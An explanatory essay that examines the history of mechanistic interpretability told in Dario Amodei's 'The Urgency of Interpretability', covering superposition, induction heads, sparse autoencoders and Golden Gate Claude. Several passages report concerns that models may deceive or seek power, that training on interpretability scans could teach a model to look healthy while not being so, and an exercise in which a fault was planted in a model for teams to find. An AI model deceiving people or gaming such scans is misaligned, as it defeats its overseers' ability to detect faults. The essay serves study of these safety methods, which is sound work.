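# How Dario Amodei's "The Urgency of Interpretability" tells the history of mechanistic interpretability

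## The essay, the history it tells and the terms it uses

Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal parts and their connections. Neural networks are the programs behind chatbots and most other current AI, and even the people who train them mostly cannot tell why they give the answers they do. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay published on his website on 24 April 2025, Dario Amodei argues that people must learn to understand these networks before they become too powerful. He also tells a short history of the field, and his optimism rests on it. He writes that "multiple recent breakthroughs" persuaded him that the problem can be solved. *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* (Gülen, 2025) reported on the essay the next day, with the essay's nearest deadline in the headline.

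Amodei is chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. He took his doctorate at Princeton on the behaviour of biological neural circuits, which may be why comparisons with brains and brain scans appear throughout the essay. According to the host who introduced him at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, before Anthropic he was a senior research scientist at Google Brain and then vice president of research at OpenAI, where he helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3.

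The central figure in Amodei's history is Chris Olah, another of Anthropic's founders. Olah started at Google Brain as an intern in 2015 and built tools there for visualising what goes on inside neural networks, according to *Who is Chris Olah?* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He led OpenAI's interpretability team from 2018 to 2020, then left with Amodei and several colleagues. He now leads interpretability research at Anthropic. Amodei has worked at the same three companies and saw the history he tells from inside them.

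### The argument and the forecast

Amodei begins by contrasting language models with ordinary software. When a video game character speaks a line, it is because a programmer put it there. Developers of a language model choose the architecture, the kind of data and the training algorithm, and the mechanisms that produce the model's behaviour emerge during training as billions of numbers. Amodei borrows Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built", and concludes that nobody can say precisely why a model picks one word over another. He blames this opacity for many of the risks of AI. Developers cannot rule out that a model has learned to deceive people or seek power, and they discover the tricks that defeat its safeguards only by chance. Testing a model's behaviour helps little when the worry is deceit, and Amodei compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist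 by asking them. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan of the model's insides that would expose its faults. But he warns that models are improving faster than the means of reading them. He describes this as a race between interpretability and the models' intelligence, and asks companies, researchers and governments to speed up interpretability research.

Amodei extends the medical comparison to treatment. A doctor takes an MRI, prescribes a drug and takes another MRI to see whether the drug worked, and Amodei imagines developers alternating in the same way between inspecting a model and retraining it. He adds in a footnote that the scan is useful because it is independent of training, so developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on what the scan shows. Doing so might teach the model to look healthy on the scan even when it isn't.

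To gain time, he proposes that governments require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He also wants controls on chip exports to China. He reasons that if the controls gave democracies a lead of one or two years, democracies could use part of it to get interpretability ready.

Amodei writes that he "would bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years, which from April 2025 means between 2030 and 2035. He also reports that Anthropic aims to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The title's urgency comes from his view that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If it did, and interpretability took the 5 to 10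 years he forecast, reliable diagnosis would come at least three years late, and only Anthropic's 2027 goal would be in time.

Interpretability has since become part of Anthropic's routine safety testing, though the research programme behind the essay has changed. According to an October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, all the company's recent system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models, include evidence from interpretability. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had shifted over the past year from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks towards work likely to help safety within about 18 months.

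### Neurons, tokens and directions

The history is hard to follow without a few terms. A neuron in a neural network is a small unit of calculation. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple rule, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. If a neuron with that rule has the weights 3 and −4, the inputs 2 and 1 give 6 − 4 = 2, so it outputs 2. The inputs 1 and 2 give 3 − 8 = −5, so it outputs 0. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the whole network does its task well.

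The neurons in a network are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the ones before it. A neuron's activation is the number it outputs on a particular input. The activations of all the neurons in a layer form a list of numbers called the activation vector. A layer of a thousand neurons gives a vector of a thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a thousand-dimensional space called the activation space.

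Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes an activation vector for each token at each layer and uses the last of these vectors to predict the next token. To find a concept such as dogs in a language model, researchers look for what the vectors for tokens about dogs have in common.

In the simplest case, one neuron would be active for dogs and inactive otherwise. More loosely, the concept may correspond to a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed proportion between the activations of many neurons. With two neurons, for example, training might assign dogs to the direction (0.6, 0.8) and taxes to (0.8, −0.6). (The example ignores the fact that some kinds of neuron cannot output negative numbers.) A token that is about dogs with strength 5 then produces the vector (3, 4), and one about taxes with strength 5 produces (4, −3). Multiplying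 a vector by a concept's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results measures how much of the concept the vector contains. For dogs and the vector (3, 4), this gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

| The token is about | Neuron A | Neuron B | Reading for dogs | Reading for taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| taxes | 4 | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| a tax on dogs | 7 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The readings along the two directions are exactly right in every row, but the individual neurons are hard to interpret. Neuron A is active for both dogs and taxes, so an activation of 3 could mean dogs at strength 5 or taxes at strength 3.75. Researchers call a neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts polysemantic. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, explains that the architecture fixes the neurons, which are the axes of the space, while training chooses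 the directions of the concepts, so the two need not line up. It likens a neuron to a cut across several meaningful directions.

The table also shows how someone might intervene in a model. Adding (3, 4) to the vector for taxes, (4, −3), gives (7, 1), which raises the reading for dogs by 5 and leaves the reading for taxes unchanged. This is called steering. It needs a direction because turning up neuron A alone would have changed both readings.

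A feature is a concept that the network represents, usually as a direction. Two features, such as dogs and taxes, can fit into two dimensions with their directions at right angles, but a third direction can't be at right angles to both. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store the extra features anyway, in what *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes as "almost orthogonal directions". *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) also uses the word for the mixing of active features. In its two-neuron example of colours, the vector (1, 1) is purple, a superposition of red and blue.

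The idea that concepts are directions is an assumption, and it has stronger and weaker versions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that claims about superposition need only the weak version, which concerns particular features that someone has specified rather than every concept in a network.

### The history as Amodei tells it

Amodei gives his "Brief History of Mechanistic Interpretability" seven paragraphs. He dates only the first two stages of the research. Anthropic published the work behind the 30 million features and Golden Gate Claude in May 2024, and the work on circuits in March 2025. His claims, in his order, are these:

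1. For decades the conventional wisdom held that neural networks were inscrutable "black boxes". Olah was one of the first to attempt a truly systematic programme to open them and understand all the pieces, first at Google and then at OpenAI.

2. Between 2014 and 2020 the field concentrated on vision models, networks that recognise images. Researchers identified some neurons that stood for concepts people understand, such as a "car detector" and a "wheel detector". Amodei compares them with the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron, the popular name for the idea that single cells in the human brain respond to particular people, and adds that researchers found neurons much like those in AI models too. They also worked out some of the connections: the car detector combines signals from wheel detectors firing below the car with other visual evidence.

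3. After leaving OpenAI to start Anthropic, Amodei and Olah turned to language models, and in 2021 the company developed some of the mathematical foundations and software that this required. It "immediately" found basic mechanisms for copying and for matching sequential patterns, along with some single neurons that represented words and concepts.

4. The vast majority of neurons, however, turned out to be an "incoherent pastiche" of many words and concepts. Anthropic referred to this as superposition. Its researchers realised that the models likely contained billions of concepts, mixed together because this lets a model express more concepts than it has neurons.

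5. Superposition blocked progress for a while. Then Anthropic, in parallel with others, discovered that sparse autoencoders, an existing technique from signal processing, could find combinations of neurons that matched cleaner concepts, which it called features. One stood for "genres of music that express discontent". The company found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which Amodei describes as a medium-sized commercial model, and used an AI system to work out what they meant, a method he calls autointerpretability. Even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more, so these are only a small fraction.

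6. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. Anthropic amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge and produced "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its model that brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

7. Most recently Anthropic moved on to circuits, groups of features that show the steps in a model's thinking. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a "Dallas" feature, which triggers "Texas", and "Texas" together with "capital" then triggers "Austin". Circuits also show how the model plans ahead for rhymes when it writes poetry and how it shares concepts across languages. Anthropic has found only a small number of them, by hand, and expects that a model contains millions.

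Later in the essay, when arguing for export controls, Amodei compresses the last three stages into a single year. He writes that a year earlier "we couldn't trace the thoughts of a neural network" or identify millions of concepts inside one, and that "today we can".

The meaning of "we" changes during the essay. Near the start, Amodei defines it as "both Anthropic and the field at large". In the passage on vision models, it must mean researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere, since Anthropic did not yet exist. In his account of work from 2021 onwards, it nearly always means Anthropic. His wording therefore does not always make clear who did what.

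### The limits he sets, and where he stands

Amodei warns that he cannot do justice to the full story of how the black box began to open, and that what he saw personally at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic inevitably colours his views. In footnote 6, he adds that the idea of breaking down a network's computations has probably been around in a vague form since neural networks were invented over 70 years ago, and that people have tried for nearly as long to explain why particular networks behaved as they did. He says Olah was unusual in seriously pursuing a comprehensive effort to understand everything that networks do, which is a narrower claim than a quick reading of the main text might suggest.

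Footnote 7 also shifts credit away from Amodei's own company, this time for superposition. He credits the basic idea to a 2016 paper by Arora and colleagues and, further back, to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from fewer measurements than normal. He traces the suggestion that superposition explains unreadable neurons to the early research on vision models. He credits Anthropic with giving the hypothesis a strong theoretical basis, at a time when it was becoming clear that the problem would be much worse in language models than in vision models. Readers who skip both footnotes get a different account of this history.

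Amodei also acknowledges that the discoveries do not yet make AI safer by themselves. He supposes that researchers had found every concept and circuit in a model, then asks, "So what?" As evidence that interpretability can help with safety, he describes an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of those used interpretability tools productively.

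The essay has practical purposes besides explanation. Amodei heads a company that does this research, and he says Anthropic is "doubling down" on it, investing in interpretability startups, and hiring scientists and engineers for its interpretability team. He also hopes to sell the results, especially in industries where customers will pay for an explanation of a decision. Elsewhere in the essay he mentions mortgage lending, where the law requires one. He adds that competitors who dislike the prospect of Anthropic gaining a "unique advantage" should invest more in interpretability themselves. All this gives him reasons to present the field as promising and his company as its leader, though it doesn't make any date or number in the history wrong. Olah (2026) later discussed such pressures in general terms in his remarks at the Vatican on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica humanitas*. He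 said that every frontier AI lab, including Anthropic, works under incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing, and that these incentives influence even people who mean well.

Olah is the only researcher Amodei names in the main text of the history. Amodei also thanks him for feedback on drafts of the essay, along with Tom McGrath, Martin Wattenberg, Ben Buchanan and "many people within Anthropic".

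## Early neurons, language models and superposition, 2014 to 2022

Amodei's car detector is a real neuron in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues described it in *Zoom In* in March 2020, when all six authors worked at OpenAI. They proposed studying a network as biologists study cells, one small part at a time. They also introduced the word "circuit" to the field for a set of features and the weights that connect them. Amodei doesn't use the word until he reaches Anthropic's recent work on language models, although his car detector was already part of a circuit.

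### How the car detector works

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it repeats each neuron's calculation at every position in the image. At each position, the neuron takes its inputs from a small patch of the previous layer. For each kind of input, it has a grid of weights, one for each place in the patch, so the grid encodes where in the patch something has to be to activate the neuron.

A grid of weights is hard to interpret without knowing what the neurons at both ends respond to. The researchers worked this out partly by collecting the photographs that activated a neuron most and by adjusting random noise until the neuron was as active as possible. They then read the weights and found that the car neuron takes its main inputs from detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies in the previous layer. It responds to windows at the top of its patch of the image and wheels at the bottom.

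A made-up example with a patch split into two halves shows how weights can do this. Suppose the weight for windows is 1 in the top half and −1 in the bottom half, and the weights for wheels are the reverse. A car the right way up activates the window detector at the top and the wheel detector at the bottom, each with strength 2, which gives 2 + 2 = 4. An upside-down car gives −4, which the neuron turns into 0. A jumble with equal amounts of windows and wheels in each half also gives 0.

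Amodei's description is close to this, but he puts the wheels "below the car", when they have to be in the lower part of the patch that contains the car. His "other visual signals" are the windows and the car body. He writes "we", although the paper thanks him but does not list him as an author.

Both accounts leave out the many small weights. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, part of the same project, wrote that they generally looked at the largest weights and did not know how much the small ones mattered. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, used the car circuit as an example when asking what justified ignoring the other connections. They tested this more generally by deleting the connections that seemed to matter least to a feature and measuring how well its activations were preserved. For one feature in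 another vision network, AlexNet, 13 of 12,864 grids produced activations that closely tracked the original's. Some features were preserved even after losing 99.9% of their connections, but others degraded quickly. A short explanation of a neuron can therefore be a good one, but researchers have to check each case.

The most thoroughly checked case was the curve detector, a simpler neuron that responds to curves at a particular angle. The team wrote weights for curve detection by hand, using only their understanding of the circuit, and the result behaved much like the original. Olah (2020) says in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well". Amodei's claim that researchers identified "some neurons" is therefore accurate.

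Many groups reported meaningful neurons during the period Amodei describes, and Olah's list of these reports includes a 2014 paper by Zhou and colleagues on object detectors. Olah began trying to explain neurons through their weights only in 2018, and Voss and colleagues believed their project was the first to read meaningful algorithms from the weights between a network's inner layers. The advance that Amodei introduces with "even" therefore belongs to the last two or three years of his period.

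### What happens to the car in the next layer

InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, but in the next layer Olah and colleagues found the car feature spread over several neurons that mainly seemed to detect other things, particularly dogs. They called this superposition. They suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear in the same place, because later layers can still distinguish them.

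They called the mixed neurons polysemantic. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Such neurons make circuits hard to read because, if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

Amodei merges the terms polysemanticity and superposition when he writes of the "incoherent pastiche" in language-model neurons that "we referred to this phenomenon as superposition". The papers call those neurons polysemantic and offer superposition as an explanation for them. In 2020 Olah still listed the cause of polysemantic neurons as an open question. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk he gave after moving to Anthropic, he called superposition "one hypothesis".

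The difference matters because a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In the earlier example, both neurons respond to both dogs and taxes, but there are only two concepts and two neurons, and the concepts' directions are at right angles, so a change of axes would separate them. In superposition, there are more features than neurons, so no choice of axes gives each feature its own. Amodei's next sentences describe superposition correctly, but his order of events suggests that Anthropic coined the term for language models, when Olah's team had already used it at OpenAI for cars and dogs.

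### The "Jennifer Aniston" neurons

The brain research behind Amodei's comparison dates from 2005, when Quiroga and colleagues recorded from single cells in people's brains. According to *Neuron Interpretation*, a set of course notes from Bau Lab, the most famous of these cells fired for photographs of Halle Berry, including some of her as Catwoman, and also for drawings of her and her written name. The cell was remarkable because it responded to all of these even though they look nothing alike.

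Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, reported similar neurons in CLIP, an OpenAI model that connects images with text. A "Spider-Man" neuron responds to the character in costume or in a drawing, to a picture of a spider and to an image of the word "spider". The closest they found to a Jennifer Aniston neuron was one for the television series *Friends*, which fires for her. Even the neurons for individual people were not perfectly selective. The one for Donald Trump also fires, more weakly, for Mike Pence.

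Amodei's "much like those" is a fair summary of these results, but his dates are slightly off. OpenAI announced CLIP about two months before the paper came out on 4 March 2021, so both fall just after the 2014–2020 era in which he places them. Ending the era in 2021 would correct this, but the era would then overlap with Anthropic's first work on language.

The same study showed a limit of examining neurons one at a time. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the researchers found no San Francisco neuron. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a post published with the paper, suggested that the information might lie in a direction or a more complicated structure.

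### Copying and pattern-matching in language models

The "copying and sequential pattern-matching" that Amodei says Anthropic found in language models refers to induction heads. An induction head is a type of attention head, a part of the model that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one. It uses that information to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If A was followed by B and A comes up again, the induction head predicts B.

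*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) illustrates the mechanism with the name Dursley, which the model receives as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When "Mr D" appears for the second time, the next token should be "urs". Two heads produce this prediction together:

1. When the model processes the first "urs", a previous-token head copies in information about the token before it. The vector for "urs" now also records that it came after "D".
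2. When the model reaches the second "D", the induction head searches the earlier vectors for one that came after "D". It finds "urs", copies it forward and makes it a more likely prediction.

The second step uses the result of the first, so the heads have to be in different layers. The rule works for any A and B, so it helps with names that did not appear in the model's training data. Olah said that nearly all induction heads form within a short stretch of training, causing a visible bump in the graph of the model's errors. He also said there was some evidence that a generalised version of them is responsible for much of a model's ability to learn from the text in its prompt.

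Amodei's short description of the mechanism is accurate. His "immediately" is also fair, because the circuit comes from a 2021 paper by Elhage and others at Anthropic, and a longer study by Olsson and others followed in 2022. The essay doesn't convey how small a part of the model's work this explains. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) point out in *Mechanistic?* that, for the sequence "ABABA", a complete account would also have to explain how the model recognises a repeating two-token pattern, and how it gets from attending to the right place to predicting B.

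Induction heads also broadened the meaning of "circuit", since the connected parts were whole attention heads instead of features. The field has kept both meanings. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, defines a circuit as a part of the model's graph of computations, whose nodes can be either components of the model or features.

Anthropic's researchers had less success interpreting single neurons in language models. According to Olah, the ones they could interpret tended to stand for very common things, such as the phrase "would not". He argued that superposition should be worse in language than in vision because language models have far more concepts worth representing, and most of them are rare. An ordinary photograph contains many vertical edges, but Olah guessed that his own name might appear only once in a hundred million or a billion tokens of text.

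### Five features in two dimensions

The more rarely features are active, the more of them can share the same neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), a group of sixteen that included Amodei, showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition*, using networks small enough to understand completely. In one experiment, they trained a network to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles to each other, and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

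Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, and the others are 144 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, its reading is 1, but its two neighbours also read 0.31 although they are inactive. This false signal is called interference. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero removes it here.

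| Active features | Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before the filter | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 | After the filter | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | Before the filter | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 1 and 3 | After the filter | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The filter gives the right answer when one feature is active, though the signal is a little weak. Longer directions and a larger subtraction would restore its full strength. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, both disappear from the result and feature 2 wrongly appears instead.

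How much this matters depends on how often features are active together. Suppose the five features are active independently of one another. If each is active half the time, two or more are active together on 81% of inputs, and the pentagon would cause frequent errors. If each is active 1% of the time, this happens on about one input in a thousand, so the network can represent three extra features with only rare mistakes. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes this as compression at the cost of interference. The filter has to be nonlinear, like the step that turns negative numbers into zero.

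The experiment proves that training can produce superposition and explains when to expect it. It doesn't show how much of the mess in a large language model comes from superposition. Olah said that real models were hard to study directly and that the evidence from them was "suggestive". Amodei is similarly cautious in footnote 7, where he claims a "strong theoretical basis" for believing that superposition was "the right hypothesis to pursue". In his main text, he states the hypothesis as fact, writing that the model "uses superposition".

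The footnote credits a 2016 paper by Arora and colleagues, *Linear algebraic structure of word senses, with applications to polysemy*, which is about words with several meanings, such as "tie". Language programs of that period gave each word a single vector, and Arora and colleagues argued that this vector is roughly a weighted sum of vectors for the separate meanings. Compressed sensing, the footnote's other source, can work with few measurements only because most of the signal is zero. In the pentagon, the signal is the five features and the measurements are the two numbers. Sparse autoencoders, Anthropic's later answer to superposition, also rely on most of the signal being zero.

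### The research the essay leaves out

Arora and colleagues' paper appeared in 2018 in a journal of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main scholarly society for language processing. By then the association's members had their own active field of research on explaining language models, but Amodei doesn't mention that field in his history. Saphra and Wiegreffe date focused studies of what neural networks learn about language to 2016 at the latest. The first BlackBoxNLP workshop on the subject was held in 2018, and the association gave interpretability its own track at its main conference in 2020, a year before Anthropic began its work on language.

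Much of this research had aims that readers of the essay would recognise:

- **Probing.** Researchers trained small classifiers to read information, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations. Critics then showed that a probe could succeed without telling anyone much about the model, and the field developed better controls.
- **Attention analysis.** In 2019 several groups linked particular attention heads to grammar, in some cases by intervening in the model as well as by finding correlations.
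- **Neuron analysis.** From 2017, researchers identified individual neurons associated with sentiment, syntax and other properties of text.

Induction heads were still an advance on this work. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit Anthropic with explaining how pairs of heads interact, whereas earlier studies had described predictable heads one at a time. They also call the circuits approach "crucial and novel" in computer vision, where most interpretability research consisted of highlighting the pixels that influenced an answer. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work from that research. They argue that in language, however, the newcomers' goals and methods directly continued an existing field.

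Whether Olah was "one of the first to attempt a truly systematic research program" depends on what counts as systematic. The academic researchers mostly asked particular questions, such as whether and where a model represents grammar. Olah's team set out to explain every neuron in one network and the weights between them, and had examined thousands of neurons by 2020. The claim holds if "systematic" means this kind of complete account, a reading that Amodei's footnote 6 supports, and "one of" leaves room for others. It is much weaker as a claim about who first looked inside language models. Amodei writes that the field "has grown and now includes" academics, which makes them sound like later arrivals, but many of them were studying language models before Olah's team.

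In footnote 9, Amodei calls it bizarre that mechanistic interpretability "sometimes seems to meet substantial cultural resistance in academia". He mentions reports, which he qualifies with "if true", that ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected a popular workshop on seemingly pretextual grounds. ICML had hosted a mechanistic interpretability workshop in 2024. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a more ordinary cause of friction. Until mid-2023 the new community shared most of its research on blogs, forums and chat servers. Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year "when we reinvent probing again", and other academics complained that the community ignored their papers and rediscovered their methods.

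Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community and have an interest in seeing it credited, though they also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. Their account doesn't settle why ICML rejected the workshop, but it makes the resistance seem less bizarre. There was scepticism outside universities too. Olah recalled a colleague of many years telling him that all interpretability research was "bullshit".

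## Sparse autoencoders, the 30 million features and Golden Gate Claude

Because of superposition, a model's activation vectors mix concepts together. Researchers can record these vectors, but they do not know which directions represent concepts or how much of each concept a vector contains. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that estimates both from a large sample of activations, without being given a list of concepts.

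### How a sparse autoencoder works

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes the SAEs that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Each SAE represents an activation vector using a few of its units, which the researchers call features, and is trained to rebuild the vector from them. It has far more features than the vector has numbers.

1. **The encoder** works out how active each unit is: fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ). Here eᵢ is the unit's list of weights, bᵢ is a constant, and ReLU is the rule that turns negative numbers into zero.
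2. **The decoder** gives each unit a direction, dᵢ, and adds the directions up in proportion to the activations: x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where c is a constant vector.
3. **The loss** is the quantity that training makes as small as possible, on average: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …). The first part is the squared error of the rebuilt vector. The second charges for every active unit, at a price λ. Multiplying by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, stops the SAE from dodging the charge with tiny activations and very long directions.

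In the pentagon example, five features share two dimensions. Suppose an SAE has five units whose directions point to the five corners, with encoder weights 1.45 times those directions and every bᵢ equal to −0.45. If only feature 1 is present, with strength 1, unit 1 outputs 1.45 − 0.45 = 1. The two neighbouring units overlap with it by 0.31, so they get 1.45 × 0.31 − 0.45, which is just below zero, and the other two get more negative numbers. ReLU turns all four into zero, which removes the interference, and the decoder rebuilds the vector exactly from unit 1.

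Units 2 and 5 could also rebuild the same vector, if each had an activation of 1.62. With λ at 0.1, this would add a penalty of 0.32 to the loss, compared with 0.1 for unit 1 alone, so training favours the simpler explanation. The penalty also lowers unit 1's best activation to 0.95, because the small error adds less to the loss than the last 0.05 of activation would. Templeton and colleagues call this shrinkage and believe it significantly harms SAEs. They also stress that the loss is only a proxy. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the units against.

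### Where the method came from

Amodei calls SAEs "an existing technique from signal processing", which is nearly right. The older technique is dictionary learning, which describes data as sums of a few elements from a large set, and an SAE is a neural network that approximates it. Templeton and colleagues trace dictionary learning to a paper by Olshausen and Field, who used it to model how biological neurons represent natural images. By 2015 other researchers were applying it to word vectors. In 2021 Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun applied it to a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, though without the surplus of elements that superposition requires.

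"In parallel with others" is also accurate, and some of the others were ahead of Anthropic. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* in 2022. Hoagy Cunningham, Sharkey and others followed in September 2023 with *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, at about the same time as Anthropic's study of a single-layer model. Cunningham also co-wrote the Sonnet study. Anthropic's contribution in 2024 was to show that the method worked on a large commercial model, which many people had doubted.

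Amodei says only that Anthropic "employed" autointerpretability, which others had developed earlier. Hernandez and others automatically generated descriptions of features in vision models in 2021, and Bills and others at OpenAI used one language model to explain the neurons of another in 2023. In the usual procedure, a language model reads some passages that activate a feature and some that don't, then writes a description of the feature. It then uses the description to predict the feature's activation on new passages, and the description is scored on how accurate those predictions are.

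Templeton and colleagues ran this test with Claude 3 Opus on 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the features scored significantly higher on average. They also checked that the SAE's features didn't simply duplicate individual neurons. For 82% of the features they sampled, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind later pointed out that such averages give a feature that is active on a tenth of all tokens the same weight as one that is almost never active, so an SAE can score well even if its most frequently active features make no sense.

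### What "over 30 million features" counts

The Sonnet study examined only the residual stream halfway through the model. This is the running vector for each token, to which every layer adds its output. The researchers chose the middle because they expected to find abstract concepts there. They trained three SAEs, also called dictionaries, of different sizes. In all three, an average token activated fewer than 300 units, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained by features.

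Many of the units were dead, which Templeton and colleagues defined as inactive throughout a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Units in the dictionary | Dead | Alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

Amodei's "over 30 million features" should have been "about 12 million." His figure is the number of units in the study's largest dictionary, of which only about 12 million were alive, meaning that they activated during testing. All three dictionaries together have only 15.5 million live units, and that total counts many concepts more than once. (The 30-million-feature dictionary that Anthropic later built for Claude 3.5 Haiku is a separate one.) The test could miss a few real features, since a feature for something that comes up once in a hundred million tokens would probably be classed as dead.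 But the researchers treat dead units as a fault of training that better methods might reduce, and nobody could identify the meaning of a unit that has never been active.

The number of features depends partly on how large a dictionary the researchers decide to train, so even 12 million is not a count of concepts. The smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven, each for something more specific. Templeton and colleagues call this feature splitting. Larger dictionaries also cover new subjects, such as a group of earthquake features that has no counterpart in the smallest one.

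A single phrase can also activate several features. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the five most active features include one for the bridge itself, one for the word "bridge" in several languages and one for famous landmarks. A model can also represent a concept that has no feature of its own by combining other features. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a model could represent with a feature for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State.

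### The billion concepts

Templeton and colleagues give no number to compare with Amodei's "billion or more concepts in even a small model". They write that they have no estimate of how many features there are and don't know how they would tell whether they had found them all, but they think it "quite likely that we're orders of magnitude short". Two orders of magnitude above 12 million is 1.2 billion, so Amodei's guess is compatible with their view, though nobody has measured the number. They also studied a medium-sized model, so their results don't support the claim about "even a small model".

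There is good evidence that features are missing. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in the largest dictionary the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They then checked chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that a dictionary was likely to include a concept only if it appeared often enough in the text. The threshold frequency was roughly one over the number of living units, so with 12 million living units, a concept mentioned once in 12 million tokens has about an even chance of having its own feature.

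By the same rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion living features. Amodei's figure may come from this argument, but the argument estimates the dictionary size needed to find a rare concept, not how many rare concepts a model has. If Olah's name appears once in a hundred million to a billion tokens, as he guessed, a feature just for him would need a dictionary roughly 8 to 80 times larger.

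Computing power is another obstacle. Templeton and colleagues expected that using their method to extract all the features from every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet would take much more computing than training the model had. That is a serious problem for enumerative safety, the idea that researchers could guarantee a model won't do anything dangerous by listing all its features. Cunningham and colleagues called this an "ambitious dream".

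### Golden Gate Claude

Two days after the study came out, Anthropic let the public talk to an altered Claude 3 Sonnet for 24 hours. *Timeline of Claude* dates the launch to 23 May 2024. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, describes typical replies. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the Golden Gate Bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024) reports in *Golden Gate Claude* that when Willison asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate".

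The feature behind this came from the largest dictionary. It responds to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it, although the researchers trained the SAE only on text. To steer the model with it, they split the activation vector at every token into the part that the SAE could rebuild and the leftover error. They then set the bridge feature to a chosen value, rebuilt the vector, added the error back and let the rest of the model run as usual.

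In the study, the researchers fixed the feature at ten times the highest activation they had seen in the SAE's training data, whatever the text was about, and Claude began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic has not given the strength used in the public version. Amodei says the feature was "artificially amplified", which is a little loose as a description of the study's method. Amplifying suggests multiplying, but the feature's activation is zero on most text, so multiplying it would have no effect.

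The experiment is good evidence that the feature influences what the model writes. The researchers had chosen the feature's label by looking at text that activated it, and the label matched what happened when they forced the feature on in unrelated conversations. The experiment is weaker evidence about how the model works normally, because the effect depended on activations that never occur in normal use. Templeton and colleagues typically had to go beyond a feature's natural range to get interesting results. At around a hundred times a feature's natural maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as repeating one token forever.

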